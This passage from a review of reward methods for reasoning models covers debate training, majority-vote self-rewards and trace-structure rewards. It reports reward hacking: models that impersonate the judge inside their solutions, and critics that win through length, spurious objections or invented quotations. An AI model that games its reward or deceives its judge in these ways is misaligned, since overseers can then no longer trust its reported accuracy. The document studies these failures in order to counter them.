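Those experiments did not train the debaters, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticized it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

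Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 60% complete, almost every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
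| Answer key | 77.3 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

The critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent this. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

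The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so this was a mild test of weak oversight. The team ran another test in which the judge could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in under 50 words. In that test, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of the standard debate. Rebuttals may therefore help in training when the judge is very weak, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them without training.

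Several other ideas failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver number its steps lowered accuracy. A critic that did not train alongside the solver helped little or not at all. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic learned slowly.

The judge in these experiments ruled on the final answer, and neither it nor the critic saw the reasoning trace. The results show that debate can protect a reward from exploitation, but not that debate makes the reasoning steps more correct or reveals which steps the model used.

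### Voting without a judge

A model can also supply its own training signal. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the model compares pairs of its own answers against a growing list of criteria. Other methods use no judge. TTRL, as described in *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct.

This works if right answers agree and wrong ones scatter. It fails if the model tends to make one particular mistake. As an illustration, suppose the model writes eight answers to the pencil problem. In five of them it adds the 5 pencils that Mia gave away and gets 29. The other three correctly say 19. The vote rewards 29, and GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

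| Answer | Number of traces | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (right) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| 29 (wrong) | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

The vote reverses every advantage, so training makes the mistake more common. The next vote will then probably favor it by a larger margin.

Sampling more answers makes this worse. Suppose the model answers independently each time and always gives either the right answer or the same wrong one.

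| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 15 is right | Vote of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 21% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote over many samples reliably finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. A good average result, like that of voting in the experiments with spurious rewards, can hide questions on which the model became more confident in a wrong answer. Voting also does not work for essays or medical advice, because two good answers rarely match.

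### Rewarding the shape of a trace

SARL ignores the answer and rewards the structure of the trace. A separate model converts each step into a list of numbers, and a program groups similar steps, such as calculations or checks. It draws a map with one point per group and connects two points if the trace moves directly between them. The reward is

SR = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how often the neighbors of a point are also connected to each other, and L is the average number of connections on the shortest path between two points. Wang and colleagues chose this reward because earlier studies found that traces with tight clusters and short paths tend to be more accurate.

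Suppose a trace sets up the pencil problem, calculates and then checks the result. Its map is a chain of three points. The middle point's two neighbors are not connected, so C is 0. The three distances are 1, 1 and 2, so L is 4/3 and the reward is 0.43. If the trace then returns to the setup, the map becomes a triangle, C and L are both 1, and the reward rises to 1. The reward would rise just as much if the calculation were wrong, as long as each step stayed in the same group.

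Even so, the method raised accuracy. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after GRPO training on past AIME problems, in percent.

| Reward | AIME 2025 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 64.5 |
| Answer key | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| Majority vote | 42.9 | 71.1 |
| Structure of the trace | 45.8 | 72.2 |

The three rewards had nearly the same effect on average, which suggests that much of the gain did not depend on access to the right answers. Random rewards had also raised the scores of an earlier Qwen model, so a run with shuffled structure scores would be a useful comparison. The traces became about 20% shorter, so longer traces do not explain the gain.

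On WildBench, a set of open-ended requests, structure rewards raised the model's score from 29.9 to 39.0. A method that rewards a model for being more certain of its output lowered the score to 29.2. These scores came from model judges, whose verdicts vary from one judge to another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward and that a well-structured trace may not be faithful.
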